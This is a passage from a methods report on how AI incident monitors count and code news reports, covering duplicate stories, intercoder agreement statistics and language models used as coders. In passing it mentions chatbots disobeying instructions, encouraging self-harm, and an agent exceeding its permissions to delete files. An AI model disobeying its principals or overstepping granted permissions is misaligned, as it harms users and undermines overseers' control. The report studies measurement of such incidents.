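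The vote in the third step protects against reporting errors less than it seems to. Many outlets print the same agency story, and each copy counts as a separate vote, so one reporter's mistake can get a large majority of the votes.

The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. Four days is enough for a car crash but far too short for a suicide that becomes news when the family sues a chatbot company, and again when the case is settled. UCDP's coders, by contrast, use sources that appear months or years after the violence, including court proceedings and truth commissions, and each event keeps a permanent number so that users can follow revisions to it.

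Before November 2024, the monitor used a simpler classifier. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes it as a model that judged whether a single sentence expressed an AI incident involving two named things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system. Its developers trained it on fewer than 2,000 examples. In their tests, 89% of the sentences it flagged did express an incident, and it found 90% of the sentences that did. It was much worse at recognising the type of harm, with a combined accuracy score of 57 out of 100.

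Before November 2024, the OECD also defined an incident or hazard as an "unexpected or unintended" event. A system that merely deviated from its expected performance could qualify. The current definition includes deliberate misuse and excludes harmless deviations. A rise or fall in the counts across November 2024 could therefore come from the new method alone. The OECD is recoding its older entries to make them consistent, which should remove those that don't belong. But it won't recover events that the first classifier missed unless it also searches the older news again.

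### Duplicates and composite stories

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) show in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* how much duplicates can matter. They searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by a user in the United States. They then inspected the matches.

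| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated instances of harm in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |

The problem grew almost tenfold in a year as measured by the first row, and tripled as measured by the second. The tripling was from one case to three, which is too few to show a trend. The remaining entries were mostly repeated reports of the same cases and the lawsuits that followed, or composite stories, which describe a general pattern rather than one event.

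The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, probably because human editors group its reports. But 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their habits pass on articles they happen to read. If a few of them lost interest in chatbots, its count of chatbot incidents could fall.

Composite stories caused a larger error there. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many instances of harm each entry described, since an entry can cover one victim or hundreds. Two entries accounted for a rise of four to five orders of magnitude in the estimate between 2024 and 2025. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to be designed to promote harm, including suicide. A third composite story, a warning from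 the American Psychological Association, had little effect on the estimate. Three of the other matches were safety tests in which researchers had provoked the bad answers.

Both large entries were true, and OpenAI's statement may be more informative about the scale of the problem than any single case. But it was an estimate for a whole population of users, and adding it to a list of individual victims makes the total meaningless. The rise also reflects when OpenAI chose to publish its estimate, since the conversations had presumably been going on for some time.

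Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That may be true of the total, but the argument doesn't apply to the trend, because a subject that becomes fashionable attracts more follow-up articles and so more duplicates.

An incident count can also include another monitor's statistics. In March 2026, newspapers reported the Loss of Control Observatory's total of nearly 700 cases. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records this news as one AI incident and lists 15 articles, all about the same study. The models classified 14 of the articles as describing an incident and one as describing only a hazard, or possible harm. The entry was given the majority label.

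The same thing happened in August, when the Observatory reported more than 300 incidents for July, nearly double June's figure. The OECD recorded this as another incident, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The March entry lists the type of harm as economic, while the August entry lists it as psychological and against the public interest, although both describe totals from the same project.

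The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to be an incident, so neither entry clearly breaks the rules. But each entry undercounts by recording hundreds of cases as one, and it may also double count, since any case that had already reached the news by itself may have its own entry. If the Observatory's totals keep making headlines, the OECD's count will rise by one each time, and a reader who compares the two monitors could mistake the increase for independent confirmation.

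UCDP's coders mark each event as clear if the source describes an individual incident, and as less clear if it gives only a total, such as 29 deaths in six days of clashes along a front line. Users can include the totals or leave them out. With a similar mark, an AI monitor could record OpenAI's statement and the Observatory's totals without counting either as an incident.

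## Measuring whether coders agree

Coders must judge whether an article describes an incident or a hazard and how bad the harm was, and they may disagree. A monitor can measure how often they disagree by giving several coders the same articles and comparing their codes.

In *Day 3*, a lecture on content analysis, Benoit (2011) ranks three tests of reliability by strength. The weakest is stability, where one coder codes the same text twice. Next is reproducibility, where different coders code the same text separately. The strongest is accuracy, which compares a coder's work with codes that everyone accepts as correct.

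The Loss of Control Observatory's 0.98 measured stability, since the same model scored the same posts three times. Its figure for human agreement was only 0.70. Eck's audit of ACLED and UCDP was closer to a test of accuracy, because it compared records with the source text. UCDP's automated tests can catch faults in a record, but they can't show whether a second coder would have read the article the same way.

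Accuracy usually can't be tested across a whole dataset. In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff points out that correct codes are rarely available, and that if they were, there would be little reason to code the material again. Krippendorff therefore prefers to measure reproducibility in practice, and tests accuracy only on small samples.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the number of reports that two coders put in the same category, divided by the number of reports they both coded. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, removes that part:

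kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the share of reports that the first coder put in a category by the share that the second coder put there gives the agreement expected by chance for that category. Total chance agreement is the sum of these products across all categories. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

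Suppose two coders read 100 reports and decide whether each one describes a serious incident. The table shows two possible results:

| | Serious incidents are rare | Serious incidents are common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both say no | 85 | 45 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
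| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the rare case, each coder says yes to 10% of the reports and no to 90%. By chance they would both say yes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the common case, each coder says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.25, or 50%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

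Percent agreement looks good in the rare case because both coders judged 85 of the reports not serious, and most of those were probably easy to code. They agreed on only 5 of the 15 reports that at least one of them thought serious, compared with 45 of 55 in the common case. A coder who said no to every report without reading it would still agree 90% of the time with a colleague who found ten serious incidents, but kappa would be 0. Serious incidents are a tiny part of the news about AI, so a monitor that publishes only percent agreement can look reliable while its coders disagree about most of the events that matter.

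Some researchers think kappa is too harsh on rare categories. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), two coders recorded which criteria people mentioned when explaining their judgements of literary style. For two criteria that seldom came up, the coders agreed 71% to 74% of the time, but kappa was only 0.27 to 0.34, and the paper attributes the gap to their rarity. However, those figures imply that the coders would have agreed about 60% of the time by chance, so they did not do much better than chance.

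*Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, gives a similar explanation for why one of its three language-model coders had 90.7% agreement but a kappa of 0.50 on one variable. The comparison also favored that coder, because the benchmark was the majority vote of the three models, including its own vote.

Kappa depends on how common the category is, as well as on how good the coder is. A coder who catches 90% of real incidents and correctly rejects 95% of other reports has a kappa of 0.85 against the correct codes if half of the reports describe incidents, but only 0.61 if 5% do. A popular rule of thumb calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", so the same coder could get either label. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and a monitor should publish the full table of codes so that readers can see where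 the disagreements are.

The choice of test sample matters for the same reason. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) used one language model to find posts in which AI agents made strong claims about their identity, and a second to check the results. The first model flagged about 5.7% of all posts, but the test sample contained 50 flagged posts and 50 unflagged ones, so the kappa of 0.37 does not estimate agreement across the whole collection, as the paper acknowledges. A more serious concern is that the second model flagged only 19 of the 50 posts the first had flagged. If the second model was right, the share of strong claims in the collection could be far lower than 5.7%.

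### Scales and larger groups of coders

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. That makes sense for unordered categories such as fraud and discrimination, but on a severity scale from 1 to 5, a disagreement between 1 and 5 is much worse than one between 4 and 5. Quadratic weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight:

weight = (difference between the two scores)² / (largest possible difference)²

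weighted kappa = 1 − (average weight observed) / (average weight expected by chance)

On a five-point scale, a one-point difference has a weight of 1/16 and a four-point difference has a weight of 1, so one extreme disagreement counts as much as 16 small ones. The formula also treats all steps on the scale as equally large, which is doubtful if one step separates minor injuries from serious ones and the next separates serious injuries from deaths.

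Both versions of kappa compare two coders. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number, and starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is how often two codes drawn at random from all the coders' pooled codes would differ. In Benoit's example, two coders read ten articles. One says yes to two, the other says yes to four, and they agree on six of the articles. The pool has 6 yeses and 14 noes, so two random codes would differ 44.2% of the time. The coders differed on 40% of the articles, so alpha is 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095. Kappa is almost the same, at 0.091. The coders' 60% agreement was therefore barely better than chance.

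Even perfect agreement can be worthless, as in Benoit's example of a procedure that files every sentence of every text under "Economic growth: positive".

### How coding errors change a trend

Coding errors can hide much of a rise in an indicator, even when the coder makes the same kinds of error every month.

Two numbers describe a coder's errors on a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of real incidents that the coder flags. Specificity is the share of other reports that the coder correctly rejects. The share of reports that the coder flags is:

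flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Take the coder from before, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and suppose that real incidents rise from 5% of reports to 10%:

- At 5%, the coder flags 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25% of reports.
- At 10%, the coder flags 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5% of reports.

The true share has doubled, but the published share has risen by less than half. The published level is also wrong, because slightly more than half of the reports flagged in the first period are false alarms.

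If the monitor knows both error rates, it can undo the damage. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first period this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, which is 5%. For the second it gives 0.085 / 0.85, which is 10%.

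The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Suppose the monitor estimated specificity by checking 200 reports that did not describe incidents, and found that the coder had wrongly flagged 10 of them. The estimate is 95%, but with a sample this small the real figure could easily be between about 91% and 97%. A flagged share of 9.25% would then be consistent with a true share anywhere from less than 1% to about 7%. The formula can even give a negative answer if the coder flags a smaller share of reports than the assumed false-alarm rate.

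A change in the error rates is more dangerous than a constant error. If the true share stays at 5% but specificity falls from 95% to 90%, the flagged share rises from 9.25% to 14%, a bigger jump than the real doubling produced. A monitor could cause this by switching to a new model or hiring less careful staff. After every such change, the monitor would need to measure the error rates again using a gold sample, which is a random set of reports that several people have coded carefully.

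### Errors that lean in one direction

The best-known test of coders in political science concerns party manifestos. The Comparative Manifesto Project (CMP) measures parties' positions by splitting their election programmes into short statements and assigning each statement to one of the 56 categories in its main coding scheme. The project hires coders, who work from a handbook and train on a test in it (Volkens 2002, *Manifesto coding instructions*).

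The categories can be hard to tell apart. *Day 6* (Benoit, 2012) reproduces the official coding of a programme by New Zealand's National Party. The coding puts a statement that people without jobs are a waste of productive effort under productivity, the party's support for full employment under economic goals, and its refusal to accept unemployment as a tool of economic management under labour groups. A careful reader could easily have put all three in one category.

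Almost all manifestos in the dataset had only one coder, so nobody could tell from the data how often another coder would have disagreed. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, tested this by asking trained coders to code sample texts supplied by the CMP and comparing the results with the project's official codes. According to Benoit's lecture, the comparison covered 17 coders for a British text and 12 for one from New Zealand.

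They also examined the effect on the CMP's most popular product, a left-right score. It uses 26 of the categories and equals the percentage of right-wing statements minus the percentage of left-wing ones. In one set of results Benoit presents, the official score was 25.2, clearly on the right, but the median score among the test coders was 5.96, close to the centre.

Random mistakes can produce such a shift. When a coder misfiles a right-wing statement, the score stays the same if the wrong category is also right-wing, and falls if it is neutral or left-wing. Mistakes therefore tend to pull both mostly right-wing and mostly left-wing texts towards the centre, so parties look more moderate than they are, even if no coder has any political bias.

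Mikhaylov and colleagues concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem and recommended a much simpler set of categories. The tests probably understate the problem, because the coders received texts already split into statements. In a separate test where coders split the text themselves, the number of statements they found in the same text had a standard deviation of 19.

The project's defenders take a milder view. In *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, McDonald and Budge argue that the data have proved robust and valid in many kinds of research, and that of two earlier estimates of random error, one greatly overstated the data's reliability and the other understated it. The two positions are partly compatible, because data with many errors can still show that conservative parties are generally to the right of socialist ones, while being a poor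 guide to whether one party moved five points between two elections. Most claims about AI risk trends are more like claims about one party's movement between elections.

The reliability figure the CMP published with its data was also a weak measure. It was the correlation between the percentages of the training text's statements that a coder put in each category and the official percentages. Two coders can get identical percentages while disagreeing about individual statements, since their mistakes may cancel out. A monitor would have the same problem if it checked only that two coders found the same number of incidents each month.

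Errors in old codes can last a long time when later studies reuse the codes. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tests whether language models know what parties stand for. It uses the manifesto data as its correct answers and acknowledges that it inherits the data's uncertainty. A model's answer may therefore be right even when it differs from the manifesto data.

Conflict researchers have found similar effects in event data. Many assume that unreliable coding only adds noise, which makes real patterns harder to see but doesn't create false ones. Researchers building a dataset on UN peacekeeping missions tested this assumption with their own coders, who recorded whether events in a country's governance met with conflict or cooperation. In the project's second stage, two people coded every report on the Central African Republic and 93% of those on Angola, but only 28% of those on Burundi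 and 24% of those on the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The comparison showed that poor coding could cause systematic errors and bias conclusions. With the better coders' data, the team largely reproduced its earlier findings, and its statistical models left less variation unexplained. Bias could arise if a coder forgot, for example, the rule to record conflict only when it was a direct response to the event and explicitly targeted the people governing or the public services involved. That coder would tend to record too much conflict in the most violent places, and a researcher might then conclude that governing provokes violence there.

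Double coding can also show which coders need more training, if the project does it throughout and not just at the start. Some projects, such as V-Dem, keep the disagreement in the data instead and adjust for it.

### The MIT tracker's pilot study

The language model behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates ten types of harm, listed in MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reported from early spot-checks that about 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that the gap was much wider for some incidents.

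A more formal test followed in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified ten incidents, using the same instructions as the model and only the reports in the AI Incident Database. The sample had one incident from each of seven areas of risk, plus a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus, which served as the correct answer in testing eight language models.

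The reviewers had a weighted kappa of only 0.31 for the severity of harm. For the risk level under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, it was 0.56. These figures became part of the "human baseline" that the models had to reach. With the original instructions, the models did as follows:

| Classification | What the coder decides | Results of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
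| Harm severity | How bad the harm was, for each of ten types | Several beat the baseline; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 did so most clearly |
| EU AI Act risk level | Minimal, limited, high or unacceptable | Four scored below zero, or worse than chance |
| Cause | Who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment | All eight comfortably beat the baseline |
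| Domain | One of seven areas of risk | Most were close to the baseline; only Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above it |
| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower areas | Those below the baseline missed it by about one incident |

The four models that did worse than chance on the EU AI Act were Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2. Sonnet 4.6 is a newer version of Sonnet 4, the model the tracker was using, so a routine upgrade might have made this classification worse without anyone noticing. Across all the models and instructions MIT tried, 57% of the errors put the risk too low and 43% put it too high.

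MIT then had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their ratings, especially ratings that differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. MIT tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications. MIT concluded that language models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline" and are a viable way to expand the tracker.

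The pilot provides little evidence for this conclusion, though it may well be true. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that sufficiently capable models agreed with human coders about as well as the humans agreed with one another, in tests that included data on political violence in Pakistan.

The baseline for severity was very low. Haiku 4.5 was among the models that beat it most clearly, yet it was the least consistent of the eight. Across the five classifications, it gave the same answer to the same incident only 69% of the time on average, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6. Beating the baseline therefore doesn't show that a coder is good. The experts may have agreed more often than the low baseline implies, because kappa can be low when most ratings fall at one end of the scale, even if raters usually give the same rating. Most incidents probably involve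 only one or two of the ten types of harm, so most of the experts' ratings would have been at the bottom of the scale.

The comparison also favoured the models. The human figure measured how often two experts agreed with each other before discussion, while the models' figures measured agreement with the consensus the experts then reached. Suppose that two experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, that their mistakes are independent, and that discussion always leads them to the right answer. They would agree with each other before discussion only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that is right 75% of the time would score above that figure despite being less accurate than either expert. A fairer test would score both the model and a third expert, who took no part in the discussion, against the same consensus.

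The pilot's ten incidents are also far too few to detect a model that is moderately worse than the experts. MIT acknowledges that one incident moves the exact-match score by 10 percentage points on three of the classifications, and it sensibly treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. If a model gets 7 out of 10 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Severity has 100 ratings, but they come from the same ten incidents, and a coder who misunderstands one incident can get several of its ratings wrong.

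The most serious weakness is that MIT wrote the new instructions to fix errors on these ten incidents and then tested them on the same ten. Trying several versions and keeping the best also inflates the result. A coder who is right 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 on one attempt, but about a 67% chance of doing so at least once in six independent attempts. The six versions of the instructions were not independent, so the inflation was probably smaller, but it would still have raised the score.

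MIT plans a larger study and says it will keep a set of human-reviewed incidents to check performance as the tracker changes. That check will work only if nobody uses those incidents to improve the instructions.

*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push them, took this precaution. It tested six machine coders on 198 conversations not used in the codebook's examples, and for one code their kappas with the author's independent labels were between 0.84 and 0.91. The study also shows how unreliable a single human pass can be. The author coded a separate set of 50 conversations and reviewed those codes before a second person coded the same conversations. On the two codes where this review added the most, the author's kappa with the second person rose from 0.33 to 0.83 and from 0.26 to 0.80. The experts' 0.31 on harm severity may therefore partly reflect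 oversights that a second look would have fixed, in which case the human baseline should have been higher.

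## Using language models as coders

The OECD's monitor and the Loss of Control Observatory use language models for most of their coding, because people could not read so much material every day. Earlier programs, such as the Kansas Event Data System, matched the verbs in a story's opening sentence against a dictionary of categories.

King and Lowe (2003), in *An Automated Information Extraction Tool for International Conflict Data*, compared one of these programs, the VRA Reader, with human coders on Reuters stories about the break-up of Yugoslavia, using a codebook of 157 categories. The Reader had labelled 10,605 events as neutral comments but only 35 as threats of military attack and four as apologies, so a random sample would have contained almost only routine diplomacy. King and Lowe instead drew up to five sentences from each category the Reader had used, plus 25 that it could not classify.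 Eight graduate students then agreed on the correct code for each of the 711 sentences.

A sample drawn this way shows how often the label "threat" is right. It does not directly show how many real threats the Reader found, which is what King and Lowe wanted to know. They used Bayes's theorem to get from one to the other:

P(label is threat, if the event is a threat) = P(event is a threat, if the label is threat) × P(label is threat) / P(event is a threat)

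The Reader was right 26% of the time, averaged over all categories. Three Harvard undergraduates who had just learned the codebook were right 32%, 23% and 26% of the time. When King and Lowe merged the categories into broader ones, the Reader scored 55% and the students scored between 39% and 55%.

The Reader's one serious weakness was that it recognised only 23% of the sentences that contained no event, while the students recognised 92% to 100%. King and Lowe thought this was tolerable because few Reuters stories open without an event. But almost nothing an AI monitor collects is an incident, so a coder with this weakness would fill the monitor's database with false incidents.

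### Following the codebook

A language model given a codebook may not apply its definitions. To test this, He and colleagues had four small open models each read 1,033 short news texts, with two actors marked in every text, and choose one of 15 categories for what the first actor did to the second.

Their measure was macro-F1. For each category, precision is the share of the coder's labels that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 combines the two:

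F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores across all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Coder | Macro-F1 on 15 categories |
|---|---|
| Language models with category names only | 0.457 |
| Language models with short definitions | 0.574 |
| Language models with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |
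| Older dictionary program | 0.463 |
| Older specialised system | 0.824 |

Without a codebook, the language models did no better than a dictionary. The full codebook helped them a lot with fine distinctions, but very little in judging whether an act was cooperative or hostile (0.893 without it and 0.914 with it). The specialised system did better than all of them. It used a model to compare the text with statements based on the codebook, such as "the source threatened the target", and then a decision tree to determine whether the act had happened or was only planned.

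He and colleagues then reversed the order of the codebook's entries without changing their wording. On 312 examples, 21.2% of the answers changed, yet accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%. The models made about as many mistakes as before, but on different texts. Checking only overall accuracy would not reveal that many of the incidents in a monitor's database now had different codes.

In another test, they swapped the category names, so that the definition of a threat now appeared under the name AID. Scores fell below 0.2. Given the sentence "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree", one model still answered THREATEN instead of AID. The prompts kept some of the old names, whether by mistake or by design, so the errors may have come from contradictory instructions rather than from the models relying on the names' usual meanings. Still, the result is a reason to be careful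 with codebooks that give an everyday word a special sense, as the OECD does with "hazard".

All four models were far from the frontier, with only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger models do better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 sorted 100 reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. Their agreement with the dataset's original codes (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.64 and 0.67, while three doctoral students averaged 0.46. The students had no training in the task, so a practised team might well have matched the models.

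The same study rewrote one vague codebook with clearer rules. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small models got worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

Other recent results are mixed. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), a model sorted 88 research papers into 22 categories. It agreed with each of two human coders (kappas of 0.64 to 0.80) more than they agreed with each other (0.62). In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) used Claude 5.5 models to classify instructions that programmers write for AI agents. The models chose the same subject area as Zarzycki, the only human reviewer, for just 43% to 50% of 60 statements. With one reviewer and so few statements, the disagreement may be due to the models, the reviewer,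 or the categories.

On this evidence, a good current model with a clear codebook can probably code about as well as an ordinary human coder. It is less certain to pass the reversal test, but a monitor can easily check by running the test on its own coder.

### Battles coded as attacks on civilians

Average accuracy doesn't measure whether a coder's errors all lean in the same direction. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, using ACLED's codes as the correct answers. The four general-purpose models, all small and open, were right 62% to 79% of the time. The two models that Muki and Owolabi had trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED were right 94% to 97% of the time.

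The general-purpose model Gemma coded 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon (18.3%) as violence against civilians, but it coded none of the 362 actual cases of such violence as battles. Those 62 errors alone would inflate the count of violence against civilians by 17%, and collecting more events would not reduce the bias.

Loaded wording also changed the codes. When Muki and Owolabi inserted "unprovoked" into descriptions of Nigerian events, 21.1% of the codes changed, compared with 4.4% after neutral edits. The changes came mainly from the general-purpose models. Loaded wording is common in AI news, so a coder with this weakness might score an agent that "went rogue" higher than one that "exceeded its permissions", even if both deleted the same files.

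Muki and Owolabi report that in Nigeria, models labeled events involving the state as violence against civilians up to 36 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because it doesn't measure the models' errors. Soldiers and rebels may have acted differently, and even the trained models, with 97% accuracy, showed a gap of more than 30 points. Better evidence is that the model Mistral more often missed events that ACLED had coded as violence against civilians when the state was involved, by 22.5 points in Nigeria.

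The trained models' high scores also call for some caution. Their training and testing both used ACLED's codes, so repeating any habitual mistakes in those codes would have raised their scores. The models also read ACLED's own short descriptions of events, whereas news articles are longer and messier.

### Suggestions for human coders

Models may be more useful as assistants than as replacements for human coders. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the whole process behind the Global Terrorism Database, which experts compile from news reports.

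The first task was to group 500 documents by the event they described. Experts found 371 groups. The best automatic method, which used GPT-4o mini to compare documents in pairs, reproduced 203 of them exactly. It matched only 105 before Gu and colleagues had the model split news digests, which report many events, into separate passages.

The second task was to fill in details such as the country, the target and the number of dead. Experts who could see the model's suggestions worked about 25% faster and adopted roughly 60% of them. They accepted the suggested country 92% of the time, but the more loosely defined location only 40%. When a report gave no casualty figure, most of the models tested usually invented one.

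People who see a model's suggestions may accept them too easily, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of the model's quality. Gu and colleagues checked for this and found that experts who had not seen the suggestions still agreed with them more than 55% of the time. Excessive trust therefore probably explains only a small part of the 60% agreement rate.

GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a current one would very likely do better at both tasks. The result still matters for the OECD's monitor, whose published method uses the same model to reject articles in the first round. When a model only suggests codes, the expert who reads them can catch a mistake, but if it wrongly discards an article at the first step, no later coder will see it.

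### Noise between runs and jumps between versions

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually picks its words partly at random. GDELT Cloud is a data service that has a model answer fixed questions about each news event, then uses a formula to turn the answers into scores. Its *Limits and error bars* reports the results of coding the same 59 events three times. On a magnitude scale from 0 to 10, the scores had a standard deviation between runs of 0.36 points. Scores for verbal events, such as threats and accusations, moved by up to 4 points.

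GDELT Cloud advises users to ignore differences in magnitude smaller than 0.72, which is twice the standard deviation (0.36). That threshold is too low for comparing two events, because both scores contain noise. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.36 × √2, or 0.51. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 16% of pairs with the same true magnitude would differ by more than 0.72. A threshold of 1.0 would reduce this to about 5%.

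Averaging removes most of this noise. For the mean score of 100 events, the standard deviation between runs falls to about 0.04. Averaging does not remove errors that every run repeats, and GDELT Cloud acknowledges that it has no set of expert codes for finding them.

Switching to a new model can change the coder's error rates and create a false trend, but running both models on the same reports can reveal this. Suppose a monitor's model flags 6.0% of June's reports as incidents, and the newer model that replaces it flags 7.5% of July's. The flagged share has risen by a quarter. If the new model also flags 7.4% of June's reports, nearly all of the rise came from the switch.

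Such gaps are plausible even between models from one company. Zarzycki's two larger models, Sonnet and Opus, agreed closely, with kappas of 0.76 to 0.89 depending on the question, but the smaller Haiku's kappas with Sonnet ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. New scoring rules caused a similar break in GDELT Cloud's series. Scores for events coded before 28 July 2026 are on a different scale, and GDELT Cloud planned to recalculate them later. It now labels the newer scores with a version so that users can see where the break is.

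A monitor can guard against false jumps in two ways:

- **Frozen versions.** The monitor keeps using one exact version of the model, with the same prompt, settings and order of codebook entries. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts, but a monitor can keep its own copy of an open one.
- **Overlapping runs.** Before a switch, the old and new coders both code the same reports for several months. The monitor publishes both series and checks whether the gap between them is stable.

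A frozen model becomes outdated as the news changes. A model from 2024 has no information about products released in 2026 and may misinterpret reports about them. The monitor eventually has to switch to a newer model, and it can then recode its whole archive. This need not cost much. Zarzycki spent about $196 on extracting and coding 341,852 statements. However, a newer model may have learned during training how an old story ended, and might code an early report using information that no reader had at the time.

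Freedom to choose the model and prompt is a risk because the choice can change the conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published research with 18 models and used the results to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Those models are now old, but a monitor could still be tempted to try several prompts after seeing the trend and choose the one that makes the better headline. It should therefore fix its model and prompt beforehand.

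### Ten runs of one model

Some projects run a model several times and take the majority answer. This reduces random noise, but the runs don't count as independent coders because they share the model's systematic errors.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models and split each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a part specific to the single answer. For the typical model, the common part made up 0.906 of the variation in errors. The number of independent answers that N runs are worth is:

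effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × common share)

Answers from repeated runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so ten runs give as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers. Thirty runs give about the same. Answers from different models were less correlated, at 0.591, but ten different models would still give only as much information as about 1.6 independent answers. Letting copies of a model debate made their answers more alike without removing the error they shared.

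The exact figures for estimating quantities won't carry over to coding news, but models share errors on other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors were more common among models from the same developer and among accurate models, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

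Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. In *Observational Equivalence*, specialists agreed with one another 60% of the time on some of the texts that had most divided the models, and 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most. A monitor can therefore send the disputed reports to people and save them much of the easy work. It should also send them some undisputed reports, because the models won't disagree when they all make the same mistake.

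A further reason for AI monitors to use coders from several developers is that many incidents involve those developers' own products. *Conduct Under Pressure*, which compared the behaviour of models from different companies, recalculated its results three times, each time without one company's models as coders. The differences between companies remained. A monitor could run the same check on its incident counts.

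### Correcting a count with a gold sample

If people code a random sample of the reports, a monitor can estimate how far the model's count is off and correct it. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. For a simple rate, the formula is:

corrected rate = model's rate on all reports + (people's rate on the sample − model's rate on the sample)

Suppose the model flags 6.0% of 10,000 reports as incident reports. In a random sample of 500 of them, it flags 6.4%, while human coders flag 4.8%. The model's rate in the sample is 1.6 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 6.0% gives a corrected rate of 4.4%. The estimate falls from 600 incident reports to 440. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this correction needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

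Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each report, so that researchers can use the corrected data in further analysis, such as a regression. Each report in the sample receives an adjusted code:

adjusted code = model's code + (human code − model's code) / chance of being in the sample

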